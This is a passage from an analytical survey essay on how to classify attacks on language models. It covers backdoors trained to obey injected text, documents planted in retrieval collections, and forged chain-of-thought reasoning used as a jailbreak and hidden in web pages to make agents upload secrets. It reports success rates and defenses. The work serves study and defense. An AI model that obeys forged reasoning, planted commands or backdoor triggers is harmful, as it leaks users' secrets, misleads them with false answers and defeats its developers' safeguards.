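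The defensive training probably left the backdoor in place because its examples didn't contain the trigger. It worked better when less of the data was poisoned. With 0.1% of the examples poisoned, StruQ cut the attack's success rate on one model from about 70% to about 7%. Filtering the training data for improbable text failed because each poisoned example repeats its original instruction, which makes the whole text more predictable than a clean example. Blending the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean one removed the phishing behavior from Llama 3, but the advertising attack still worked 50.2% of the time on Llama 3 and more than 90% of the time on the other two models.

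The training step is a backdoor, with a data contributor as the attacker and the model's developer as the first victim. The later step is an indirect injection by whoever controls the web page, and it harms the user. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, this one needs the attacker's command on the page as well as the trigger, so a detector might catch it. Limits on the agent's tools should also help. Neither defense has much evidence yet, because Chen and colleagues' main comparison covers only reminders in the prompt and further training.

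Given a harmful request between the triggers, the poisoned Qwen2 model complied, but the poisoned Llama 3 model refused. This is only one example from each model, but it suggests that a model can learn to obey the wrong person and still refuse forbidden requests.

### Documents that lie and documents that command

Surveys disagree about whether planting documents in a collection that an application searches is poisoning or injection, and so do papers about the attack. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted five texts per target question among about 2.7 million others and got the model to give their chosen answer to 97% of the target questions from one standard set. Their attacker could neither read the collection nor query the model. Each planted text has one part that gets it retrieved and another that misleads the model.

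Zou and colleagues call this "knowledge corruption" and distinguish it from jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors. They note that injections contain instructions, which are easier to detect, and aren't written to be found by a search. A jailbreak has to overcome a refusal, but here the user asks an ordinary question that the model wouldn't refuse. Unlike in a typical backdoor attack, the attacker doesn't change the training data.

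Other papers use different labels:

- *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) calls it data poisoning and defines the result as $\mathcal{D}' = \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}}$, the original collection plus the attacker's documents.
- *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also calls it poisoning, and includes documents that contain malicious instructions.
- *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) treats poisoning a collection as a way to deliver indirect injection, for example through a product review with instructions that human reviewers can't see.
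- *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) puts knowledge poisoning and indirect injection in separate classes.
- *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes planted misinformation as related to both injection and jailbreaking but distinct from them.

Much of this disagreement arises because a planted document can state something false or give the model a command. In either case, the attacker is someone who can add to the collection, the victim is usually the person who asks the question, and the attack happens during use. For both, the company can restrict who adds documents and screen what the search returns. Only the goal field differs, since an attacker who plants a false statement wants a wrong answer, while one who plants a command may want an unauthorized action.

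That difference matters when a company chooses its other defenses. A detector that looks for instructions may catch the command but will miss a false statement about who runs a company. Taking away an agent's tools limits the command's effects but doesn't stop the model from repeating the falsehood. Zou and colleagues found that neither rewording questions nor checking for improbable text was sufficient against their attack. A survey could use "planted document" as the main label and add "indirect injection" when the document contains an instruction.

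### A web page that imitates the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a part of the conversation reserved for the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes an attack called CoT Forgery (for "chain of thought"), in which the attacker writes text that sounds like this reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed.

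They first used the method as a jailbreak, adding the forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of such requests when asked plainly or with standard jailbreaks. With the forgery, three of the models complied more than 80% of the time, and the three versions of GPT-5 complied between 17% and 52% of the time. Forged reasoning that justified complying because the user was wearing a green shirt worked about as well as a plausible argument.

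Ye and colleagues then hid the same kind of text in 100 Wikipedia pages and asked agents to summarize them. Each page contained a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except against one small model, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When forged reasoning justified the upload, the command succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time against every model.

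The web page uses a jailbreak technique and may also overcome a refusal, since the agent in one published example first noted that it shouldn't upload secrets. The attack can therefore reasonably also be called a jailbreak, but the attacker is the page's author and the victim is the agent's user. The company can keep secrets out of the agent's workspace or block uploads to unknown addresses.

### Reasons to study the attacks together

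Forged reasoning shows why someone who studies only injections should still read about jailbreaks, since a trick that works in a chat window may soon appear on a web page. Damianakis and Psounis found overlap between the two when they compared their categories with those of another scheme. The other scheme's jailbreak techniques, such as personas, fiction and meaningless strings, matched their own families of injection techniques. Its delivery routes, goals and later stages had no match, because their categories cover only how attackers write the text.

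The other scheme, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), divides attacks into seven stages, as security analysts do for conventional malware. One stage, prompt injection, gets the attacker's text into the model's input, and the next, jailbreaking, gets past the model's restrictions. Someone who studied only one stage would miss how the attack continues. But the paper goes too far when it calls a successful jailbreak the key to the later stages, since the stranger's email to the assistant, for example, works without one.

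*PIDP-Attack* (2026) combines an injection in the user's question with documents planted in the collection, and reports success above 90% on most models that follow instructions. Two simpler attacks, one using only a computed prompt and the other only planted text, often succeeded less than 1% of the time. The paper's results don't support its conclusion that the combination is necessary, because planting disinformation alone worked 54% to 93% of the time on one set of questions, and PoisonedRAG did even better. The combination also requires more access than planting a document, since the attacker must change a question too.

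### Who the model takes to be speaking

Ye and colleagues make the strongest case for joint study because they trace both kinds of attack to one weakness. They argue that models largely ignore the marks showing where each piece of text came from and instead judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, which they call *role confusion*. Forged reasoning would then work because the model mistakes it for its own, and a command on a web page because the model mistakes it for the user's.

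To test this, they had another language model reword each forgery, keeping the argument but removing phrases typical of the target model's reasoning. In the chat test, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The meaning was meant to stay the same, so the drop is good evidence that the forgeries worked because of their style.

They also measured how the models represented the speaker by placing the same web text between the marks for different roles and training a linear probe to recognize the role from the model's activations. Because the text never changed, the probe could learn only the effect of the marks. On forged reasoning, it gave an average probability of 79% that the text was the model's own, compared with 68% on the model's real reasoning. After the rewording, the probability fell to 29%.

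For web pages, Ye and colleagues paired the same command with 212 different introductions, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the probe scored as least like user text and 70% of the time in the group it scored as most like user text.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that attacks that imitate a role often work because the model mistakes who is speaking. The evidence is stronger for chat, because the rewording changed the style directly. Chat attempts with the highest probe scores succeeded 90% of the time and those with the lowest 9%, but half of those attempts were the reworded versions, so this partly repeats the earlier result. In the web page experiment, the introductions that sounded most like a user worked best, though an introduction could also have persuaded the model in other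 ways. The probes covered only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

The explanation also doesn't cover every jailbreak. In a footnote, Ye and colleagues limit their claim to jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted speaker, which they call prompt injections. A user who claims to be a researcher and asks for a sample phishing email is still speaking as the user, so the model hasn't mistaken the speaker's role. The paper's terminology can also mislead a survey writer, because the title refers to prompt injection but the fall from 61% to 10% comes from harmful requests typed by a user, which are jailbreaks under most of the definitions compared earlier.

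### What a common cause leaves separate

If a model could always identify the source of the text it reads, forged reasoning should fail both in a chat and on a web page. Since that one improvement would help against both attacks, people who train models have good reason to study them together.

Several other attacks would still work. The supposed researcher could still persuade the model to write a phishing email. The model would identify a planted document as part of the collection but might still treat its contents as true. A model with Chen and colleagues' backdoor might identify the text as part of a web page and obey it anyway, because its training had rewarded doing so.

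The attackers, the victims and the defenses outside the model would also differ as much as before. Banning accounts would stop only the person who types forged reasoning into a chatbot, and blocking uploads would protect only the agent's user.

Research on hidden reasoning that Willison (2026) discussed on 11 August shows the same split. Some providers return a model's reasoning to customers in encrypted form, which customers can send back later. The researchers gave one model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company and jailbroke the weaker model into revealing it. They also got a model to think about uploading a file to an outside server, then passed that reasoning to another model, which was much more likely to follow it than an ordinary injection. Both attacks relied on replaying the encrypted text, so one defense outside the models could cover both the jailbreak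 and the injection. Tying each encrypted block to one customer and one model would prevent much of this without training the models to tell who is speaking. The researchers could no longer carry out either attack after they had told the companies.

The reply to the argument for studying the two attacks together is right about attackers and victims, but it goes too far if it means that the attacks never share a defense outside the model. Whether the attacks share one depends on the access each attacker needs, which a survey can record.

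### One record for each stage

A survey can give an attack as many labels as fit, provided it records a separate threat model for each stage. A stage needs its own row only when the attacker, the access or the victim changes. Without that limit, a seven-stage scheme could give one email seven nearly identical rows.

| Attack | Stage and label | Attacker | Victim | Where a defense can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
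| Poisoned feedback | Training: backdoor | Annotator | Provider | Separating the writing of requests from the ranking of replies |
| | Use: jailbreak | User who knows the trigger | Hard to name | Screening the model's output |
| Edited model | After training: backdoor | Supplier with the weights | Developer who adopts the model | Choosing the supplier, checking the file against the original |
| | Use: jailbreak | User who knows the trigger | Hard to name | Screening the model's output |
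| Backdoor for injected text | Training: backdoor | Contributor of examples | Developer | Checking where the examples came from |
| | Use: indirect injection | Owner of a web page | Agent's user | Limiting the agent's tools |
| Planted document | Use: planted document, and injection if it contains an instruction | Anyone who can add to the collection | Person who asks the question | Controlling and screening the collection |
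| Page with forged reasoning | Use: indirect injection with a jailbreak technique | Owner of a web page | Agent's user | Blocking uploads, keeping secrets away from the agent |

This table covers five attacks in eight rows. Counting the rows would make two-stage backdoors look more common than one-stage attacks.

Success rates belong to stages too. Chen and colleagues' 98% against SecAlign on one model, like the rates for other backdoors, covers only the second stage. For the whole attack,

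$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{planted}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{planted}).$$

If an attacker had a hypothetical one in ten chance of getting enough poisoned examples into the data, the 98% success rate would fall to 9.8%. Chen and colleagues don't estimate the real chance, so a survey should leave the rate for the planting stage blank.
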